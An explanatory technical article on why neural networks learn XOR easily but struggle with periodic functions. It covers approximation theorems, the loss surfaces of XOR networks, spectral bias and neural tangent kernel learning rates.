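# Why neural networks learn XOR easily but struggle with periodic functions: what a network can represent and what training finds

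## What a network can represent and what training can find

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to make the function's outputs match a set of examples. This can fail in two ways. Sometimes the network cannot *represent* the target function because it is too small or has the wrong form, so no setting of its numbers computes that function, either exactly or to a stated accuracy. In other cases such a setting exists, but training does not *find* it from an ordinary random start in a feasible number of steps. Researchers call the first a problem of expressivity and the second a problem of trainability.

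A network with a handful of units can learn XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Networks not much larger often do badly on a sine wave, even though it looks easier to copy. We cannot tell from the bad result alone whether the network is unable to represent the wave or training failed to find the right weights.

### The network as a formula

The building block is the neuron, or unit. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it as the function σ(w·x + b). The unit multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the products (that sum is w·x), adds a further number b, the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function σ, the activation. A network with one hidden layer feeds the same input x to n such units and combines their outputs with a second set of weights:

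f(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

The units are called "hidden" because they sit between the input and the output, and their number n is the width of the network. With a single input, the formula has 3n + 1 adjustable numbers, so a network with 100 hidden units has 301. A deeper network passes the outputs of one hidden layer to another as inputs, and depth is the number of layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) counts the final sum as a layer and so calls the formula above a depth-two network, while others count only hidden layers.

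Without a curved or bent σ the whole construction is pointless. If σ(z) = z, each layer computes a linear function plus a constant, and stacking such layers gives another function of the same kind, so the network can draw only straight lines and flat planes. These are the common choices, with their values at three points:

| Activation | Formula | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
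| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| sine | sin z | −0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most widely used activation function today. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight segments joined at corners. Two units are enough to represent the absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Sine never levels off, and a network with sine activation can represent a sine wave with a single unit, whereas a ReLU network has to approximate it with straight segments.

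Without biases, a network can be unable to approximate some functions. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) gives an example using sine. Sums of terms sin(wx) with no bias are always odd functions, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), so no number of them can approximate cos x on the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a bias of π/2 solves this, because sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

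### Gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error. For examples consisting of inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ, the squared loss is the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every weight and bias a little against its own slope:

new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)

Here θ stands for any one of the adjustable numbers and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

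In the simplest case, a model f(x) = wx has one weight, which starts at w = 1, and is trained on one example (x = 2, y = 6). The prediction is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the update gives w = 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, the prediction rises to 5.2, and the loss drops to 0.64. A second step brings w to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. If the learning rate is too large, the loss can increase. With η = 0.3, the first step overshoots to w = 5.8 and the loss rises to 31.36.

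With a million examples, each exact step of gradient descent would require evaluating the network a million times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, so each step is noisier but takes less computation. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights at once by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input. The weights start at random values, partly because two hidden units that started out identical would always receive identical updates and act as one.

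In the one-weight example, the loss is a parabola in w, and training with any small enough learning rate leads to its lowest point. For a network with hidden units, the loss surface is the training error as a function of all the weights. This surface is generally not bowl-shaped, even though the squared loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the network's output. It can have flat regions where the slope is almost zero and low points that are not the lowest, so a small learning rate no longer guarantees that training reaches the lowest point.

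### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved versions of the same result about what networks with one hidden layer can represent. For any continuous function g on a closed, bounded region and any error ε > 0, there is a width n and a choice of weights and biases for which the network differs from g by less than ε at every point of the region.

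Cybenko's version covers the unit cube, where each input lies between 0 and 1, and every continuous activation that tends to 0 for large negative inputs and to 1 for large positive inputs. Hornik and colleagues allow any closed and bounded region, and the activation can have jumps if it never decreases and has the same two limits. In both versions, the width is chosen after the target and the permitted error, so the theorem does not guarantee that one network size will work for every target.

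Tanh fits after a shift and a rescaling, which the constant c and the output weights absorb. ReLU is unbounded, so neither theorem covers it directly. But ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 and stays there, and Hornik and colleagues list this ramp among their examples. The result therefore holds for ReLU networks, using at most twice as many units. Cybenko covers sine separately, and Hornik (1991) extended the theorem to every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Leshno and colleagues then showed that, for a very broad class of activations, one hidden layer suffices if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units contribute to it. This 1993 version is sometimes credited to Cybenko, for instance in Halverson's *Pre-Strings Lectures on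 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A construction in Sutherland's course notes *Universal Approximation* (2025) makes the theorem concrete for one input between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit outputs 0 below some threshold and 1 from the threshold onwards. If the target's slope is never steeper than M, the thresholds are placed ε/M apart, and each unit adds the target's change since the previous threshold. The sum is a staircase that agrees with the target at every threshold. Between two thresholds the target can change by at most M × ε/M = ε, so the error never exceeds ε. The network needs M/ε units, rounded up, which is 100 units for a maximum slope of 10 and an error of 0.1. The weights are calculated directly from known values of the target, without training.

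### What the theorem leaves open

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. This is true within the region the theorem covers, but two of these three causes are large problems in themselves, and another kind of failure occurs outside that region.

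A network can need an enormous number of units. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The staircase idea shows why, since with ten inputs and steps of 0.1 along each, the unit cube breaks into ten billion boxes. Sutherland notes that exponential growth with the number of inputs is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions, whatever the method of proof. Most functions of interest are far from arbitrary, though. Zhao describes a 1993 theorem of Andrew Barron for targets whose Fourier transform, which describes how to build them out of waves, meets a certain condition. For these targets, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n as the width n grows, with no grid of boxes. Sutherland adds that any yes-or-no function a computer can evaluate in T steps has a network of size at most proportional to T². So when a target can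 be built or computed in few steps, the number of units is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Expressivity, the range of functions a network can represent, "does not ensure" trainability, as Kawaguchi and Huang put it in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Finding the right weights is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. Sutherland points out that this holds even for a single ReLU unit with squared loss. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks exist whose outputs have any chosen number of holes and separate pieces, but adds that gradient descent may not consistently reach them.

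In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a ReLU network of width 128 on the parity of five bits (whether the number of 1s is odd). Training failed completely when every input bit was a fair coin flip, but reached a perfect solution when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. The architecture and the target were the same both times, so what the network can represent cannot explain the difference.

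Although training can be hard in the worst case, several theorems show that gradient descent fits the training examples when the network is overparameterised, meaning much larger than it needs to be to represent a solution. Some early versions required on the order of n⁸ parameters for n examples, which is about 4 × 10³⁷ for 50,000 examples. Kawaguchi and Huang reduced the requirement to roughly n for activations such as tanh. They also trained an image network with 11,169,994 parameters to 100% accuracy on its training examples, including 50,000 images of random noise with random labels. These theorems guarantee a fit to the training examples, not accuracy on new images, since random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to them.

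The theorem gives no guarantee outside the region. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) states that networks can approximate every continuous function uniformly only when the inputs stay within a fixed bound. It also proves that a network with one hidden layer can approximate, over the whole unbounded space, any continuous function that approaches zero far from the origin. A sine wave doesn't approach zero, so this result doesn't cover it, and a network that approximates it well between 0 and 1 may output any value at 50.

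### Three questions and a unit of measurement

Zhao writes that a trained network is useful only if three things happen together. These conditions raise three questions for any learning problem. Can the network represent the target, and with how many units? Does training find weights that do so? Does the result hold beyond the training data? The last question covers two quite different tests, because new inputs may fall in the gaps between the training examples or outside the region they cover.

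For periodic targets, what a network can represent and what training can find both depend on how fast the target repeats. A function g is periodic if there is a distance p > 0 with g(x + p) = g(x) for every x. The smallest such p is the period, and the frequency, 1/p, is the number of complete cycles per unit of x. The wave sin(2πkx) has frequency k and period 1/k. Many papers instead give the angular frequency, the factor w in sin(wx), which is 2π times as large.

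The steepest slope of sin(2πkx) is 2πk, so for an error of 0.1, Sutherland's staircase uses 63 units for a wave with one cycle between 0 and 1 and 629 units for a wave with ten. In one dimension, the number of units needed to represent a wave therefore grows only in proportion to its frequency.

The cases start with XOR on four points, then move to waves of one variable, including a sine, a triangle wave and a sine of unknown frequency. The last cases are functions of many inputs: parity, a sine along one hidden direction, and modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

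## Two inputs, four points: XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so the whole problem consists of four examples:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training uses all four, and no other inputs exist to test the network on. A network that fits these points has learned XOR completely.

### One threshold unit is not enough

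The perceptron, an early trainable network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, ends in a linear threshold unit. This neuron outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and otherwise it outputs 0. To compute XOR, its two weights and its bias would have to meet four conditions at once:

- (0, 0) gives 0, so b ≤ 0.
- (1, 0) gives 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- (0, 1) gives 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
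- (1, 1) gives 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. So no linear threshold unit computes XOR.

We can also see this geometrically. The unit splits the plane along a straight line, with output 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The four inputs are the corners of a square, and XOR has the same value at opposite corners. If a line separated the two pairs of corners, the centre of the square would have to be on both sides of it, because the centre is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and also halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). XOR is therefore not linearly separable. A straight line can get three of the four corners right, for instance by computing OR, which differs from XOR only at (1, 1). A purely linear model trained with squared loss does worse. It predicts 1/2 at all four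 points, because neither input alone carries any information about the answer.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A hidden layer removes it, but researchers then had no widely known method for training one. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which could train one, and XOR was among their test problems. XOR soon became a standard benchmark. Scott Fahlman's benchmark entry *XOR* describes it as "perhaps the simplest learning problem that is not linearly separable". Bland's *Learning XOR* (1998) takes its epigraph from James McClelland and Rumelhart, who had remarked ten years earlier, "One could almost write a book about the process of solving XOR".

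### A solution with two hidden units

Two ReLU units are enough to represent XOR exactly:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Writing s for the sum x₁ + x₂, the four cases work out as follows:

| Input | s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

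The unit ReLU(s) counts the 1s. The unit ReLU(s − 1) stays at 0 until both inputs are 1, when its output weight of −2 cancels the count of 2. A single ReLU unit could not compute XOR, whatever its output weight and constant. Its output only rises or only falls along one direction in the plane, so separating high outputs from low ones again divides the plane with a straight line.

The solution depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their sum, s = x₁ + x₂. XOR is 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2, so the problem reduces to fitting a function of one variable that rises once and falls once. The wave (1 − cos πs)/2 takes these values because cos πs is 1, −1 and 1 at the three points. Since −cos πs = sin(πs − π/2), a single sine unit with an output weight of 1/2 and an added constant of 1/2 represents XOR.

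XOR is therefore a periodic function sampled at three points. These points span only one bump of the wave, which the ReLU network fits with a tent. Elsewhere the tent and the wave mostly differ. At s = 0.25 the tent has height 0.25 and the wave about 0.15, and at s = 3 the tent is at −1 and the wave at 1. These differences don't affect XOR, because two bits can only sum to 0, 1 or 2. They matter for longer sums, because the parity of n bits samples the same wave at n + 1 points and so has more bumps as n grows.

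### Why the smallest ReLU network usually fails

Whether gradient descent finds such weights is a separate matter. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, settled it for a simplified network whose training they could follow step by step. Their inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and the correct label y is +1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ. This swaps the two answers of XOR, which makes the task no harder or easier. The hidden units come in k pairs and have no biases:

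N(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₖ·x) − ReLU(u₁·x) − … − ReLU(uₖ·x)

Every w and u is a vector of two weights. The w units push the output up and the u units push it down. Training changes only these vectors, while the output weights stay at +1 and −1. Each example adds a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − yN(x)), which reaches zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The vectors start as very small random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero.

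One pair is too few because the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) point in opposite directions, so w₁·x, and therefore the output, can be positive for only one of them. Two pairs are enough. With w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (−1, −1), u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (−1, 1), each unit is active at one corner, and the output is 2 for equal inputs and −2 for unequal ones. The smallest network of this form that can represent XOR therefore has k = 2, or four hidden units. It needs more than the two units of the earlier solution because it has no biases.

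Brutzkus and Globerson proved that with k = 2, gradient descent ends up misclassifying at least one of the four inputs with probability at least 3/4. This bound comes from the units' random initial directions.

A w unit is active on an input if w·x is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero, and that input doesn't affect its training. Since w·(−1, −1) = −w·(1, 1), each w unit starts out active on exactly one of the two equal-input corners. The starting weights are symmetric around zero, so the two corners are equally likely.

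Training never moves a w unit from one of these corners to the other. Suppose the unit starts active on (1, 1). That example can only push its weights further towards (1, 1). The examples (1, −1) and (−1, 1) may also change the weights, but they are at right angles to (1, 1), so they leave w·(1, 1) unchanged. The example (−1, −1) would reduce w·(1, 1), but the unit is never active there.

To cover both equal-input corners, the two w units must therefore start on opposite sides, which happens with probability 1/2. By the same argument, the two u units cover both unequal-input corners with probability 1/2. The w and u units start independently, so all four corners are covered with probability 1/4. Training fails in the remaining 3/4 of cases, when either one corner (probability 1/2) or two corners (probability 1/4) are uncovered.

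If both w units start on the side of (1, 1), for example, the output at (−1, −1) can never rise above 0, though its label is +1. Training pushes the u units until they are also inactive at (−1, −1). Every hidden unit then outputs zero there, so the gradient from that example is exactly zero, and the network is in a bad local minimum.

The same count works for any k. The w units all start on one side with probability 2/2ᵏ, and so do the u units, which means that every corner has at least one unit with probability (1 − 2/2ᵏ)²:

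| Pairs k | Hidden units | Probability that every corner has a unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 56% |
| 4 | 8 | 77% |
| 8 | 16 | 98% |
| 17 | 34 | 99.997% |

Brutzkus and Globerson proved that for k above 16, gradient descent fits all four points with a probability of at least about 99.7%. The threshold comes from their method of proof, which uses a general bound to guarantee that each corner starts with at least k/2 − 2√k units. This number is positive only when k exceeds 16. Judging by the table, training already succeeds nearly every time at k = 8.

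They also state that training takes at most 16√k/(√k − 2) steps, which is 31 steps for k = 17 and 22 for k = 50. This bound cannot hold for every learning rate η their theorem allows. In one step, the combined output of the w units on a corner rises by at most 2kη. With η = 0.01/k that is 0.02 per step, so the output needs about 50 steps to rise from near 0 to 1. The bound is plausible only near the top of the allowed range of learning rates. The argument about which corners have a unit does not depend on this bound.

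In their experiments, a network with k = 50 solved XOR and one with k = 2 got stuck, as the theory predicts. The larger network's weight vectors gather around the four corner directions, and with η = 0.01/k the theorem puts each one within about 14 degrees of its corner. Its hundred hidden units therefore form many approximate copies of the four-unit solution, rather than a more complicated one.

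XOR itself cannot show whether spare units also help on new inputs, so Brutzkus and Globerson extended the task. In their version, the input is a row of pairs, and the label is +1 if at least one pair has equal values. They trained each network size 100 times on 12 examples. Four hidden units can represent the rule, but 62 runs with four units fitted all the training examples, compared with 79 runs with six units and 94 with eight.

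A network can fit the training data perfectly and still learn the wrong rule. The proof covers training sets in which every +1 example contains all four possible pairs and every −1 example contains both unequal pairs. On these sets, a network with k = 2 fits the data but learns the wrong rule with a probability of at least about 0.69, because it can fit every example by detecting only one of the two equal pairs. Networks with k of at least 120 learn the right rule almost every time.

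### Does XOR have bad local minima?

The trap in the four-unit network depends on ReLU units without biases. Most earlier work on XOR used sigmoid or tanh units with biases, and researchers disagreed for years about whether those networks have bad local minima or only saddle points. The slope of the loss is zero at both kinds of point. At a local minimum, no small change of the weights lowers the loss. At a saddle point, some small change does, so training can slow there but normally escapes.

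Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1996), in *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima*, studied a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. The direct connections can replace one of the hidden units in the two-ReLU formula, because the sum s is never negative and so ReLU(s) is just s. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that every minimum of this network has zero error and that all other points of zero slope are saddles. The regions containing the saddles have zero volume, so training reaches the correct solution in the limit with probability one.

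In *XOR has no local minima*, Hamey (1998) looked for paths through weight space along which training could leave a supposed local minimum, and concluded that XOR has no such minima. At about the same time, Coetzee and Stonick, in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, used a numerical method to list points of zero slope one after another for a tanh network with two hidden units. They found an extremely large number, with far more saddles than minima.

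*A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, 1999) describes a region of local minima with non-zero error in a network with three hidden units trained on XOR's four examples. This was a counterexample, because researchers had taken it as proven that a network with one hidden unit fewer than the number of training examples has no bad local minima.

Shen (2016), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of the Difficulty in Learning with Feedforward Neural Networks*, shows where the general argument fails. At any point of zero slope, the four output errors must solve a system of linear equations, one for each weight. If four of these equations are always independent, all four errors must be zero, and bad local minima are impossible. Shen could guarantee only two independent equations for the network with two hidden units and three for the network with three, so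 non-zero errors remain possible. This does not prove that bad minima exist, but the 1999 counterexample does for three hidden units.

Part of the disagreement comes from the activation function. Sigmoid and tanh level off for large sums but never become completely flat. Some of the supposed minima are therefore approached only as the weights grow without limit. The function 1 + e⁻ʷ, for example, keeps falling towards 1 as w grows, so it has no minimum at any finite w. But at w = 50 its slope is about −2 × 10⁻²², and training stops making progress.

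According to the review in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), later work by Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found this pattern with two hidden units. There were no bad minima as long as the units had not levelled off, but local minima appeared once some weights were effectively infinite. Whether XOR "has local minima" in that network depends on whether these points count. A ReLU network clearly does have them, because ReLU is exactly flat for negative sums and the trap lies at finite weights.

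The choice of loss matters too. In *Visualising Basins of Attraction*, Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019) compared squared loss with cross-entropy, which penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. They ran 90 noisy downhill walks from random starts in each setting, using a sigmoid network with two hidden units and nine adjustable numbers.

With starting weights between −1 and 1, the walks settled at four loss levels under either squared loss or cross-entropy. At all four, the loss surface curved upwards in every direction, as it does at a local minimum. Walks that settled into one of the better minima rarely left it. With starting weights between −10 and 10, the walks settled at six levels under squared loss, four of them minima, and at four levels under cross-entropy, three of them minima.

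Squared loss has extra places where training can stall because its slope can be very small even when the network is badly wrong. If a sigmoid output gives probability 0.01 to an answer whose correct value is 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the sum entering that output unit has size 0.99. For squared loss the size is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02, which is about fifty times smaller, because the sigmoid has nearly levelled off. These walks rely on slopes and curvatures computed at finite weights, so a region where the loss keeps falling very slowly as the weights grow towards infinity can look like a true minimum.

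Mehta and colleagues added a regularisation penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squares of all weights and biases, which raises the loss at very large weights and so prevents minima at infinity. They used tanh units and cross-entropy, and varied λ from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁶. They then searched, with tools from chemical physics, for every minimum of networks with one to six hidden units.

At λ = 10⁻⁶, the networks with one or two hidden units had minima at which they misclassified some inputs. This is unavoidable with one hidden unit, because such a network cannot represent XOR without direct connections. With three or more hidden units, the only minimum that did not fit all four points was the one where all the weights are zero and the network gives both answers a probability of 1/2.

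The penalty creates this all-zero minimum. Near zero weights, a tanh network is almost linear, and no linear function lowers the loss on XOR. The first terms that can lower it are products of four weights, while the penalty grows with the square of each weight. The penalty outweighs these terms only when the weights are smaller than very roughly √λ, which is 0.001 for λ = 10⁻⁶. In one network with a single hidden unit, the barrier around the all-zero point was only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ high. A network with ordinary random starting weights will almost never start inside this barrier.

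The number of minima grew rapidly with the number of hidden units and fell as the penalty became stronger. With six hidden units and λ = 10⁻², there were only two minima besides the all-zero one. One used all six hidden units, and the other used three, with every weight of the remaining three at zero. Both gave the correct answers probabilities between 0.85 and 0.91. With λ at 10⁻³ or below, those probabilities were at least 0.99, and at 10⁻⁶ every minimum used all six units.

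In these larger networks, the solution with the fewest active hidden units, two, was always a saddle point rather than a minimum. It had one downhill direction for each unused unit, so training tends to spread the solution over more units than it needs.

Mehta and colleagues caution that earlier studies often built their loss functions differently, so their surfaces may not be directly comparable. This caution applies to the three-unit network, where Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found a bad region and Mehta and colleagues, with their penalty, found only the all-zero minimum. A list of minima also doesn't show how often training reaches each one. Hundreds of minima are harmless if they all fit the data, as most of those in the six-unit networks do, but a single bad minimum is a serious problem if most random starts lead to it.

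In practice, training a network with only two hidden units often fails. *Investigating basin volume with XOR networks*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes one that never got beyond 75% accuracy (three of the four corners), even after the experimenters tuned the training settings. With a third hidden unit, the network reached 100% on the first run. When the experimenters then deleted the middle hidden unit from the trained network, it still classified every input correctly, so the third unit was apparently needed only during training. This is one small experiment, though it agrees with the result for the four-unit ReLU network, which could represent XOR but usually failed to learn it.

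Even the smallest cases are still not fully understood, and *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) calls the way backpropagation converges on XOR "surprisingly complex". Very wide networks are more predictable, in that the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures similarity between inputs, determines how fast they learn XOR. A network with some extra hidden units learns XOR easily, but the smallest network that can represent it learns it unreliably.

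## A sine wave on a fixed interval

A network's output has to rise once and fall once to fit XOR. Between 0 and 1, sin(2πnx) goes through n full cycles, so a network that fits it needs more bends as n grows.

### Counting the pieces

A ReLU unit with a single input x, weight w and bias b has one kink, at x = −b/w. The slope of a network with one hidden layer of m such units can change only at these kinks, so its output has at most m + 1 linear pieces.

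The wave changes sign 2n − 1 times strictly between 0 and 1. A straight piece crosses zero at most once, so a piecewise-linear function that matches the wave's sign everywhere needs at least 2n − 1 pieces, and the network needs at least 2n − 2 units. A zigzag with 2n − 1 units is enough, or 99 units for 50 cycles, because one unit with its kink at 0 sets the opening slope and each of the others reverses the slope once.

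Approximating the wave accurately takes a few more pieces per cycle. If straight segments join points of the wave that are a distance h apart, the error is at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative, which is (2πn)². With eight segments per cycle, h = 1/(8n) and the error stays below 0.08 at any frequency. Fifty cycles then take 400 units, or 1,201 weights and biases. The staircase construction would use 3,142 units for an error of 0.1. With extra layers, a network can produce the same number of pieces with fewer units, as the next section explains.

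Networks in everyday use have far more than 400 units, so if one fails to fit fifty cycles, the cause must be the training or the data.

### Low frequencies first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained such a network, with six layers of 256 ReLU units, on 200 equally spaced points between 0 and 1. The target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, each shifted sideways by a random amount. A single hidden layer of 199 ReLU units can fit any 200 values at such points exactly, so this network had more than enough capacity to fit the data.

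They trained it for 80,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every step used all 200 points, which removed the noise of SGD. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

The network fitted the waves in order of frequency, lowest first. It did so both when all ten waves had the same amplitude and when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fast waves made up most of the error. Rahaman and colleagues named this tendency spectral bias. Other researchers call it the frequency principle.

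In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained the network on waves with frequencies from 10 to 50, then shifted all its weights together by a small random amount and measured how much of each wave survived, averaging over 100 random directions for each size of shift. The high frequencies faded at much smaller shifts than the low ones. Weights that produce a high-frequency wave therefore have to be set precisely, and they fill only a small part of the space of all weights. This suggests that training should take longer to find them, though this result alone doesn't show how much longer.

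Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, trained a network on the sum of two waves, of frequencies 4 and 14. The network fitted the slower wave after 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 to fit the sum.

The bias can be useful. In another experiment, Basri and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits after changing half of the labels at random. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rose sharply and then fell, as the network began to memorise the wrong labels. Random errors in the labels behave like high-frequency noise, so stopping training early prevents the network from fitting most of them. If the target itself oscillates fast, stopping early also prevents the network from learning part of the target.

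### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel explains the ordering and gives a rate. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a correction at one input changes the network's output at another.

Suppose training lowers half the sum of the squared errors, and let eⱼ be the error on example j. One step of gradient descent changes each weight θ by −η times the sum over j of eⱼ × ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θ, where ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θ is the slope of the output at xⱼ with respect to that weight. To a good approximation, the output at any input x then changes by −η times the sum over j of K(x, xⱼ) × eⱼ, where

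K(x, x′) = the sum over all weights θ of ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x′)/∂θ

This function K is the neural tangent kernel. For the one-weight model f(x) = wx from the first section, the slope of f with respect to w is x, so K(2, 2) = 2 × 2 = 4. That example used the whole squared error rather than half of it, which doubles the size of each step. With η = 0.1, every step should therefore multiply the error by 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2, which matches the errors of 4, 0.8 and 0.16 in that section.

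With n training examples, the errors form a list of n numbers and K is an n × n table. Some lists keep their shape when we multiply them by this table and only change in size. These are the table's eigenvectors, and the factor λ by which each one changes is its eigenvalue. We can write any list of errors as a sum of such patterns. One step of training multiplies each pattern by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps what remains of it is approximately

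exp(−ηλt)

A pattern with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times as long to learn. The pattern's starting size doesn't affect this factor, which fits the finding that the network did not learn the fast waves first even when they had larger amplitudes.

The formula assumes that K stays constant during training. In a real network, K depends on the weights and so changes with them. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) restates two theorems by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, which show that in the limit of infinite width, K no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays constant during training.

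### The rate on a circle

To turn the formula into a prediction for waves, we need the eigenvalue of each frequency. Basri and colleagues worked these out for inputs spread evenly round a circle. There K depends only on the angle between two points, so the patterns that keep their shape are the waves cos kθ and sin kθ, which go through k cycles in one turn. For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases, in which only the hidden layer learns, the eigenvalues are:

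- 1/π² + 1/8 for k = 1
- (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k
- 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards

For large k, both of the last two formulas are close to 1/(π²k²), so the learning time grows as the square of the frequency:

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00405 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00104 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 0.0000406 | 100 |

If a network needs 1,000 steps to learn the wave with frequency 5, it needs about 100,000 steps for the wave with frequency 50.

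The eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k² because a factor of 1/k appears twice. Changing a hidden unit's bias moves its kink, which raises or lowers the output by the same amount everywhere on the unit's active side. Over that stretch, the crests and troughs of a fast wave almost cancel, leaving a remainder proportional to 1/k. This factor enters first when the errors move the bias and again when the bias moves the output.

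Basri and colleagues then trained networks on single waves at 1,001 points and counted the steps until the error had dropped to 5% of its starting value. They summarised the growth in learning time as a power of k:

| Network | Measured power of k |
| --- | --- |
| One hidden layer, no biases (even frequencies) | 2.15 |
| One hidden layer with biases | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | 1.94 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 2.11 |

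All four are close to the predicted 2, although the theory covers only the networks with one hidden layer. A skip connection, or residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output. When the inputs lay on the surface of a sphere instead of a circle, the time grew roughly as k³.

The match is less good elsewhere. Very low frequencies took somewhat longer to learn than predicted. In the example with frequencies 4 and 14, the eigenvalues imply that frequency 14 should take about 15 times as long to learn as frequency 4, but it took 440 times as long (22,000 passes instead of 50). We can infer the order in which the waves are learned from that example, but not the rate. The factor of 100 between frequencies 5 and 50 also applies to inputs on a circle, whereas Rahaman and colleagues used a number between 0 and 1 as the input and trained with Adam.

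### The same calculation for XOR

When XOR's inputs are written as −1 and 1, its four input points lie on a circle at angles of 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, and their labels in that order are +1, −1, +1 and −1. These labels equal sin 2θ at the four points, so XOR matches a wave of frequency 2 around the circle at those points.

A network without biases can represent this wave but not sin 3θ. Each unit ReLU(w·x) equals half of w·x plus half of |w·x|. The first part is a wave of frequency 1. The second part has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies. The network's output therefore has no odd frequencies above 1, as Basri and colleagues proved. When they trained such a network with 2,000 hidden units on 51 points of cos 3θ, it fit the points by combining even frequencies but was badly wrong between them. Adding biases removes this limitation.

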